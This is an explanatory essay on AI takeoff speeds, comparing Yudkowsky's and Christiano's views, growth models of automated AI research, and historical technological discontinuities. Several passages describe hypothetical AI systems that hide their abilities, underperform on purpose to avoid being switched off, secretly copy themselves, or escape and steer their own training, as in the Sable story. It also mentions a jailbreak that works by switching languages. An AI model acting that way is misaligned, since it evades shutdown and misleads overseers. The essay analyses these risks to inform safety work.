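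The formula also supports Christiano's view. At *k* = 0.5 each human improvement already yields 2 in total, at 0.9 it yields 10, and at 0.99 it yields 100. A developer whose systems gradually approached the threshold would see its research speed up a great deal before they reached it. Growth also starts slowly just above the threshold. At *k* = 1.001 the number of improvements in each round doubles only after about 693 rounds, which is 13 years if a round takes a week and less than 12 hours if it takes a minute. A developer would therefore get no warning only if rounds were very short, or if *k* jumped from well below 1 to well above it.

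Yudkowsky sketched a story with such a leap. A company tentatively uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, alongside a dozen other experiments. The next generation works on itself and gets substantially better at it, and the excited staff give it ten times the computing power. The resulting AI is more deeply general, realizes that it should hide its abilities, and builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility, meant to illustrate a precursor with 95% of the code but far less than 95% of the effect. One such case is enough to show that a precursor can exist without having a proportionate effect, but not that this is likely.

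The blogger Scott Alexander makes roughly this complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Alexander couldn't see what in AI corresponds to the decay of neutrons. He argued that any AI that can keep improving itself is in some sense already past the threshold, so the speed of takeoff depends on how long each improvement takes, which might be years for a system about as able as a clever person. Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff also requires a gap, in which AI helps a little, then technology improves for a long time without AI becoming more helpful, and then superintelligence arrives. Alexander saw no evidence for the gap, and suggested that labs where interns do much of the work are evidence against it. An intern may do two-thirds of a project and still need the professor for the rest. If AI did two-thirds of the work instantly and people did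 the rest at their old speed, research would go three times as fast.

But Christiano's case is also incomplete. He expects usefulness to rise smoothly because developers are trying hard to make AI useful, whereas evolution was not trying to make apes good at technology. This suggests that somebody will notice an easy improvement and make it, but it doesn't show that easy improvements will be small.

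### Thresholds in usefulness

A skill can improve steadily while its usefulness changes abruptly. Suppose an AI must get every step of a task right and its mistakes are independent. The table shows its chance of finishing tasks of three lengths as it becomes more reliable.

| Errors per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
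| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who cares only about 100-step tasks would find the AI worthless at the first level of reliability and very useful at the last. But the error rate falls by the same factor from each level to the next, and someone who also tested 10-step tasks would have seen the progress coming. People can therefore anticipate a threshold like this if they know which easier task to test. They may not know, particularly if no AI has done the important task before.

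The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised this problem in a comment that Alexander quotes. Another commenter had shown that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Gwern replied that you can't tell from perplexity scores when a model stops being a toy and becomes useful. Alexander illustrates this with a hypothetical model whose score improves steadily by one point a year, but which is useless after 20 years and strong enough to take over the world after 21.

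Christiano answered that he was also willing to predict gradual progress in things people care about, such as the jobs AI does or what customers pay for it. He said that if Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures too, he should propose better ones. This is a fair demand, but meeting it would not settle the matter for AI research. Sales figures average over thousands of uses, so they can rise smoothly while the one use that matters for takeoff goes from worthless to valuable within a year.

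Skills also develop unevenly. *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement* divides self-improvement into S-curves, one for each kind of work that helps to build the next AI. Weak systems can help with some kinds of work, while others require much more intelligence. On each curve, AI contributes little at first, then a lot, and then less again as improvements become hard to find. If the curves overlap closely, AI's total contribution rises without a pause. If there is a gap between two curves, the speedup in research grows for a while and then levels off. Observers during that pause could reasonably think that the feedback had ended, even though the next curve might be steep.

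### Whether the effects would reach anyone's measurements

Even a useful AI may have little visible effect on the economy. Yudkowsky thinks rules and slow institutions prevent most of the benefits a better technology could bring. If designing a vaccine already takes a day and approving it takes far longer, an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. The company that ends the world might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but regulators would not have approved the car until a few years later. He also expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale.

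Christiano expects so much money to be going into AI by then that nobody could easily get far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that a large total doesn't mean that every promising direction is crowded. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with that kind of corporate hardware was trying to build a similar system. Christiano answered that mostly individual programmers had worked on Go until a large lab took it up, and that even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. Heavy investment therefore makes it less likely that a precursor goes unnoticed, but only in the areas that receive the money.

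These barriers mostly affect the public. A developer doesn't need a regulator's approval to use a model in its own research, and it can see the results there long before they appear in national statistics. The people running a prototype would therefore not normally be surprised by what it can do, even if everyone else was.

Deception could remove that advantage. Yudkowsky grants that an AI which can conceal 95% of what its actions mean will exist before one which can conceal them completely, perhaps by two hours. But the weaker AI would not act, because it would expect to be caught, so a small change in the ability to hide produces a large change in behavior. Alexander gives an example, with invented numbers, of an AI that has an IQ of 200, doubling every six months, and needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expects people to switch it off once they know how close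 it is, its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year.

The same reasoning means that an AI has little to gain from hiding its abilities until hiding would work. Systems too weak to hide their abilities successfully would either show them or be caught hiding them, so the developer should have accurate measurements up to that point. After that, the measurements might level off, and a developer could easily mistake this for the plateau that the S-curves would produce. An AI that held back on research tasks would also slow the research, making the plateau look real.

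### Whether people would read them correctly

Yudkowsky expects people to misread the measurements even if the developer has good ones. He predicts that before any AI plans to avoid detection, a weaker one will partly understand its situation and avoid some of the things its operators would mark as bad. He thinks the operators will probably be pleased that it knows what they dislike. He also expects the first signs to cause less of a reaction than safety researchers imagine, and points to how slowly governments approved and produced vaccines during the Covid pandemic.

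According to Yudkowsky, smooth trends may well underlie all the surprises, and people may be able to find them afterwards. But to use them in advance, one would need to have watched the same thing happen on a few other planets, to know where on the trend the important changes fall. Christiano replied that anyone who says events keep proving the gradualists wrong must be willing to make predictions beforehand. They had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky also expected ordinary trends to continue for most of the time left. Alexander's summary is that Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until we suddenly die.

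If Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views lead to the same predictions until late on, years of smooth progress are only weak evidence for Christiano's. Likewise, Yudkowsky can't count past surprises as support unless his view made them more likely than Christiano's did. Telling the two views apart would take a measured change in the pace of AI research itself. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Christiano expected this kind of sign, but it can't show how much time is left.

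### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares revived the argument in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that humanity gets only one real attempt at making it safe.

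In *More Was Possible*, a review in *Asterisk*, Collier objected that this conclusion needs a fast takeoff, which the book barely mentions and never defends. She argued that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one attempt. She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but that it had spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff. Collier noted his response in her revised review and disagreed with it.

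Max Harms, an alignment researcher who also works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that the book's fictional scenario is deliberately written so that the AI can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. He also denied that continuous progress has to be slow, since *AI 2027* extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion. He compared having one attempt to having one chance to deflect an asteroid, where earlier spaceflight is relevant experience but a miss is still final.

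Harms didn't think anyone expected no warning signs. In his view, developers already see a steady trickle of them, but none is blatant enough to make most developers change course. This differs from Yudkowsky's case of the hour-old precursor. In Harms's account, the weaker systems exist, have effects, and are recognized by some people, but too few act on the warning.

Replying in the comments, Collier withdrew her strongest wording, that everything in the book depends on an intelligence explosion, but held that the book's story still needs a radical discontinuity between the dangerous AI and earlier systems. In that story, developers set an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. It works out how to change itself through its own training and how to get around what it has learned about not escaping. Collier read this as an AI waking up with new abilities and desires.

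Another commenter disputed almost every detail. The book says that in 2024 AI models had already thought about avoiding retraining. Sable's new powers come from three technical advances by its human engineers, which the commenter compared to the changes between recent generations of real models. Sable is the first system clever enough for its plan to succeed, and in any continuous story some system has to be first. The commenter did accept that an AI deliberately steering its own training would be a new ability.

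Both readings fit the text, because one concerns Sable's thoughts and general skill, which continue a trend, and the other concerns its success at escaping, which goes from never to once. Collier then asked a harder question. If Sable only does more intensely what earlier models did, why wouldn't the lessons from those models help to contain it? The commenter replied that safeguards have often failed to carry over. A model trained in English to refuse requests for drug recipes could still be persuaded to answer in Portuguese, and an AI whose concepts change as it learns may not trigger alarms built around its old ones. Collier thought this was a good reason for caution but did not prove that every safeguard must fail, and she noted that many had worked.

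She also doubted that there is one level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. Taking over would need experiments, materials and luck as well as intelligence, so there could be a wide range of intelligence at which AI outdoes human experts but still can't defeat everybody. If that range exists and takes years to cross, people will spend those years with systems much closer to the dangerous ones than today's are. Collier credited Buck Shlegeris's review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, with the related point that AI will keep improving until superintelligence is built, so the world that builds it will have changed by then. Harms welcomed her answer and agreed that the book doesn't show that disaster is certain.

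Harms had already given a reason why even long experience with weaker systems might mislead. An AI that clearly can't take over has no use for thoughts about doing so, and may not have them. The first system that could succeed might then also be the first to put serious effort into scheming. If so, years of honest behavior from its predecessors would be weak evidence of how it would behave. Harms said it was hard to tell whether the first dangerous system would differ in this way.

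## What growth models say about how much warning there would be

A long series of weaker systems is useful as a warning only if its last stages don't go by too quickly. Researchers have borrowed equations from the economics of innovation to estimate how quickly they might go. The simplest equation for AI that helps to improve AI is

dA/dt = h + qA

where A is AI capability, counted from zero at the time when AI starts to help, and dA/dt is the amount it rises in a year. People add h each year and AI adds qA, so an AI twice as capable contributes twice as much. At first qA is tiny and capability rises in almost a straight line. Once qA is much larger than h, capability grows exponentially. The pace has doubled when AI contributes as much as people do.

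In this additive model, AI's contribution always stays in proportion to its capability. In reality it might rise faster than that, because better systems have better ideas, or more slowly, because the easy improvements run out. A power law allows for both:

dA/dt = kA^p

When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each takes less time, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. The hypothetical system that went from human level to far beyond it in just under six months followed this equation with p = 2. Ord shows that the infinite value depends on making progress proportional to a power of A. If progress is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity.

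### Why a measured doubling does not fix the warning time

If AI doubled the pace of research, that alone wouldn't show how much time was left before rapid takeoff, as an invented example illustrates. Let the pace be the number of times AI software doubles in quality per year, which stays constant if people make steady progress without AI's help. In the additive model, let A be a score that rises by one point with each doubling in quality, and let q be 0.76 a year. In the power-law model, let A be the quality itself, with p = 1.5. Both models start with quality growing at a rate of 1.1 a year, which would double it in about seven and a half months. The table shows the pace as a multiple of the original pace.

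| Month | Additive model | Power-law model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 18 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 36 | 9.8 | none (infinite at month 22) |

In both models, the pace doubles after about 11 months, when software is about four times as good. Going from 2 to 10 times the original pace then takes about 25 months in the additive model and 9 in the power-law model, because each doubling in quality adds about half the original pace in the additive model but multiplies the current pace by 1.4 in the power-law model. The first two doublings take the pace from 1 to 1.5 to 2 in the additive model and from 1 to 1.4 to 2 in the power-law model, so nobody with real, noisy data could tell the models apart at month 11.

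If a doubled pace is the first detectable sign, and responses stop working at ten times the original pace, a developer would have 25 months of warning in the additive model and 9 in the power-law model. A public that heard the news six months late would have about 19 months in the first model and just under 3 in the second. With better instruments, a developer who could detect a pace of 1.4 times the original would gain roughly five months in either model, but still wouldn't know which growth path to prepare for.

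Ord reaches the same conclusion more generally. Without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The measurements still provide some evidence, and Ord suggests also checking whether the feedback is getting stronger or weaker over time. But near the borderline, the long-run behavior of these equations is extremely sensitive to small differences, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

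The choice of scale also makes it harder to tell whether progress is accelerating. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. People who disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating may therefore be describing the same events on different scales.

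### From researchers to the exponent

The value of p would matter less if there were no way to estimate it. Recent models of AI research derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, as part of what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about half, because some of them repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers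 have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

With a fixed number of human researchers, this equation doesn't even allow steady exponential growth. But suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives the power law again, with

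p = 1 + λ − β

Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the growing supply of researchers more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the work. Ord notes that this is a model of an explosion in AI labour, since the systems become more numerous but not more intelligent. It may be something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Many writers express the same condition through the returns to research effort, r. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They count a new capability as a doubling if it helps research as much as a doubling in efficiency would.

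If r = 0.7, each doubling of software needs 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of cumulative effort, so it takes 2^1.43, or about 2.7, times as much work as the previous one. The automated workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the work takes 2.7/2, or 1.35, times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r = 3, each doubling takes 1.26 times as much work as the last and therefore 63% as long. After the same first month, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, if one ignores duplication.

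Eth and Davidson use r for the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities are above 1 in exactly the same cases, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ a good deal. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In the example with r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems now improve at roughly that rate, with the help of growing hardware. They also consider a case where r = 0.9 and the first doubling takes only three days. The first year then brings about five years of progress at today's rate, the second year one and a half, and the third about one. Someone living through that first year might well mistake it for an explosion, and early measurements wouldn't necessarily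 reveal the mistake. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the second takes 32 days when r is 0.9 and 28 when r is 1.1.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI has automated anything by dividing the rate at which software improves by the rate at which research effort grows. Eth and Davidson took several such estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. For algorithms in general, they divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers, which gives 4. After allowing for kinds of improvement that these figures leave out, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power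 was growing fast, and an explosion in software alone would not have that growth.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives later estimates of r for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last of these, for language models, excludes values below 1. The best-known recent calculation uses these estimates. It appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

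From these figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress. They average the subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the pace is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality raises the pace by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace increases tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now, they take about 17 months in total. Progress that takes a year today would then take five weeks.

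The same figures imply a warning time. The pace doubles after about nine and a half months and reaches 10 times the original only seven or eight months later. By then the software is more than 350 times as good as at the start. Someone who watched only the pace would see a tenfold change and might underestimate how much the systems had improved.

The result depends heavily on r and on the assumption about duplication. The next table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months but sets λ to 1, so that ten times as many researchers get exactly ten times as much done.

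| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time until the pace is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | never |
| 1.07 | 96% | 7.6 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 72% | 14 months |
| 3 | 63% | 11 months |

At the low end of the 1.2 to 1.9 range, the tenfold pace therefore arrives after about three years rather than one and a half. The average λ used by Chan and colleagues, 1.40, is also a little odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. Tadepalli and Ord both assume that λ can't be above 1. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio r raises the estimate from 17 months to 23. This is still fast, but the assumption about λ affects the result almost as much as the data do.

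The data have other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This estimate would be inaccurate if useful work came from neighboring fields whose workforce grew at a different rate. They also measured the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. A summary of Ho and Whitfill's post calls the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain.

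### How suddenly AI takes over

Chan and colleagues' calculation starts at full automation but assumes today's pace of progress. By then, though, AI would already have been doing more and more of the research, and the pace would probably have risen. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) examines this transition by comparing how much faster progress would become with 1% more AI workers and with 1% more people. The transition starts when the effect of the extra AI workers is a tenth of the effect of the extra people, and ends when it is nine-tenths. Forethought thinks this could take anything from months to decades. In its worked example, which uses an additive model, the transition takes almost nine months, and the pace rises from 1.1 to 1.9 times the original.

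The handover is unlikely to be instantaneous, because every feedback loop includes a delay and AI learns to do different tasks at different times. The delay is about three months for training a leading model, many months for getting a new chip design into production, and years for building a chip factory. Both reasons apply least to software, where the tasks are less varied and entirely digital, and the companies employ the experts whose work they want to automate. Forethought therefore expects the handover to happen first and most suddenly in software, then in chips.

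Forethought also cites estimates of how much faster software research would be just after the handover than just before it. They range from 2 to 20 times, and Forethought calls them very speculative. The argument for a large figure is that a company might replace a few hundred researchers with millions. Chan and colleagues show how the number could reach millions. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million working days of research every day, which they say could be ten times too high or too low. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

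The more the pace rises during the handover, the less warning is left afterwards. If software doubles in one month instead of 4.5 by the time of full automation, then with Chan and colleagues' exponents, reaching ten times today's pace would take a little over two months after that instead of 17. Most of the warning would come before full automation, and a government that waited for full automation would miss it.

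### Bottlenecks that hide progress

AI could also do much of the research for years without speeding it up much. Suppose a project needs all its tasks, people do them one after another, and automated tasks take no time. Then the speed-up is 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of people's original working time that went to the tasks now automated.

| Share of the work automated | Length of a 100-day project | Speed-up |
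|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 days | 1 |
| 50% | 50 days | 2 |
| 90% | 10 days | 10 |
| 99% | 1 day | 100 |

If the automated share rises by ten percentage points a year, research takes five years to double its pace and four more to reach ten times the original pace. Going from 10 to 100 times then takes less than eleven months. Automation advances steadily throughout, but someone who sees only the output would think that little happened for years and then a great deal happened at once. The developer could see more, because it can record which tasks its staff no longer do. A doubled pace like the one METR measured at Anthropic can also go with a much larger labour uplift, because researchers may get far more done on some tasks while others still hold them up.

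Tadepalli builds this bottleneck into a full model of AI research, published in October 2026. The standard equation treats enough weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks, and the tasks depend on one another. AI improves in capability (the share of tasks it can do) and in efficiency (how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power).

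Efficiency and capability improvements can't replace each other. If efficiency rises quickly but capability rises too slowly, the company has an enormous supply of AI labour for some tasks but has to wait for people to finish the rest. If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, AI can do nearly everything, but the company has to spread the same computers over more and more tasks. It then has, in effect, no more researchers than before, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. A lasting acceleration needs both to grow fast enough compared with the research effort. It doesn't need AI to do every task, and in this model the human share keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

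Tadepalli then estimates a version of r for each. The efficiency of AI models at a fixed level of performance has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. After removing the contribution of growth in computing power, Tadepalli gets returns of 3.45.

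In a hypothetical case where half the work is already automated, the 60% figure implies that the bottleneck might ease quickly. Three doublings of the horizon, which take 13 months at the recent rate, would reduce the human share from 50% to 20%, then 8%, then 3%. If every task is still necessary and automated tasks take no time, the speed-up rises from 2 times to about 30 times. These speed-ups are upper limits, since real AI systems take time and need computers.

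Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability grew fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges that one person chose to cover the existing evidence. It also isn't the share of simulations with a fast takeoff, because an explosion in this model means only that growth eventually keeps accelerating. With r = 1.07, the acceleration could take years to become dramatic, as the table of doubling times shows.

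The simulations are probably most useful for deciding what to measure. Explosions occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Outsiders can estimate it roughly from the prices of openly available models, but only the developers know how efficient their unreleased models are. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI workers. With those figures, a regulator could estimate r for itself.

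### Experiments and training time

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If AI provides millions of researchers but the company can run no more experiments than before, most of those researchers may have little to do. Whitfill and Wu have analyzed this limit, and according to Chan and colleagues, their limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power a given experiment needs but increase the size of the best models in the same proportion.

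Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like that. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also make each experiment more informative by catching errors in advance, choosing more promising ideas and stopping a run as soon as the result is clear. But past researchers kept finding easy improvements that worked only at a new, larger scale, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scale to explore. If experiments are the limit, the timing of an acceleration would depend partly on deliveries of new chips, which suppliers and governments can track more easily than ideas.

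Waiting for data and feedback from the world could also slow progress, though less in AI research than in other fields. An AI agent can change training code, run it and see whether the result is better. In biology, it may have to wait for cells to grow. AI research could therefore speed up well before the sciences where the public would notice an effect.

Eth and Davidson think the time it takes to train models would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Leading training runs can now last three months or more, and a company has to finish training a better AI researcher before it can fully use it. But if better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the length of the next run to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 80% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit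 into ten months, since 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. Companies can also improve a finished model with better tools or shorter rounds of extra training.

Ord doubts that the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to make, can keep shrinking indefinitely. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of their own computers in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough, however large the improvement in each round. He thinks very fast growth that stays finite is more likely, since some steps will always take a while.

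A minimum generation time doesn't guarantee gradual progress. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability is 2 after the first round, then 6, then 42, and 1,806 at the end of the year. It never becomes infinite, but the last model is 43 times as capable as the one before it. A smooth equation would pass through every value between 42 and 1,806, but the company would never have a system with those values, except perhaps during training. Ord notes that larger gains per model would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

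The number of rounds also limits how many useful measurements anyone can take. In the power-law example, the developer takes nine months to go from twice to ten times the original pace. If each model takes three months to train, only three new models appear in that time. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for their main training runs.

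Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases. People working without AI first produce steady exponential growth. AI then shortens the generation time, and growth accelerates. When the generation time can't fall much further, growth becomes steady again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off as the systems approach some limit. Under these assumptions, growth accelerates only while AI is taking over the work. An observer who sees steady growth and concludes that feedback has stopped could be looking at the fastest phase. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

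### The assumption of smoothness

None of these equations can test whether a jump will happen. Capability rises smoothly in the additive model and the power law because both assume a smooth function. Estimates of r have the same limitation, since they average over years of papers and many algorithms. Ord's rounds produce steps, but a fixed rule sets the size of each step from the one before. If one missing idea makes a nearly useless system work, r and p will not have changed before that idea is found.

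Whether a jump is likely depends on things the growth equations leave out. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the arguments about AI risk, one of them is how many breakthroughs remain before human-level AI. If only one or two remain, each might bring much of the remaining progress. The last step could also be a "missing gear", a part without which the rest barely works. For example, a project to copy a human brain into a computer might be 99% complete and still have produced almost nothing useful.

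A modeler can add a jump to a growth model by hand. Suppose that in the power-law example, one discovery makes the software four times as good overnight at the start. The pace doubles at once, so the developer loses the 11 months it would have had to watch the acceleration build, but it still has nine months before the pace is ten times the original. If the discovery makes the software 100 times as good, the pace is ten times the original that same day, and there is no warning time. The equation gives the correct result in both cases, but it can't be used to predict which discovery to expect.

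## What past technologies, human evolution and economic history show

The history of technology gives some idea of how often jumps happen, which growth equations can't show. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which continued until 2020, examined 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas for points far above the earlier trend. The measures ranged from the height of buildings to the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

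The researchers measure a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They call a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

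| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
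| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a bomb across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a bomb across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for conducting without resistance | 140 |

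Nine of the ten were engineering projects whose leaders knew roughly what they were trying to build. The public also had warning of some of them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, mentions repeated failures to lay a transatlantic cable before one worked, and a newspaper prize for the first non-stop flight. The gun, the bomb and the missile were military secrets, so few people besides their builders knew about them beforehand. Only the superconductor surprised the people who found it. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 a material superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related one did so above 90.

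In this respect, AI development is more like searching for superconductors than building bridges, because developers can't determine a new model's abilities from its design.

### How the count depends on the measure

Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. Grace found them more common than expected, though still not common. The rates for technology in general are probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly.

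Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow.

The researchers normally extend the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and this choice can matter a great deal. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity on a definite date, in this case in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (No infinite ship followed. By many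 measures, it took forty years for anyone to build a larger one.)

Measuring jumps in years of progress creates a different problem for AI. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 131 days. If it rose a hundredfold overnight, that would equal less than two and a half years of progress at this rate, well short of the ten-year minimum for even a small discontinuity in the AI Impacts count. Reaching that minimum would take a sudden increase of about 250 million times. Most of the trends in the study moved far more slowly, so a low rate of jumps equal to a century of progress among them is poor evidence against a leap in AI that people would find enormous.

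The study also leaves out measures that start from zero, because the first example of anything, such as a roller coaster, would trivially be infinitely many years ahead of the previous trend. Some new technologies do start high on a measure, though. AI Impacts points out that the first aeroplane was already about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to work up to that from machines the size of an albatross. AI Impacts doubts that this happens with anything important, because an important technology should also cause a jump in some broader, older measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. That is a reasonable way to judge a technology afterwards, but it is less useful for warning, since the broader measure moves only after people have put the technology to use.

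### Nuclear fission, from the inside and the outside

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as an example of a system whose precursor was only an hour old. But its builders had far more than an hour's notice, and outsiders could no longer follow the work during the two years before it succeeded.

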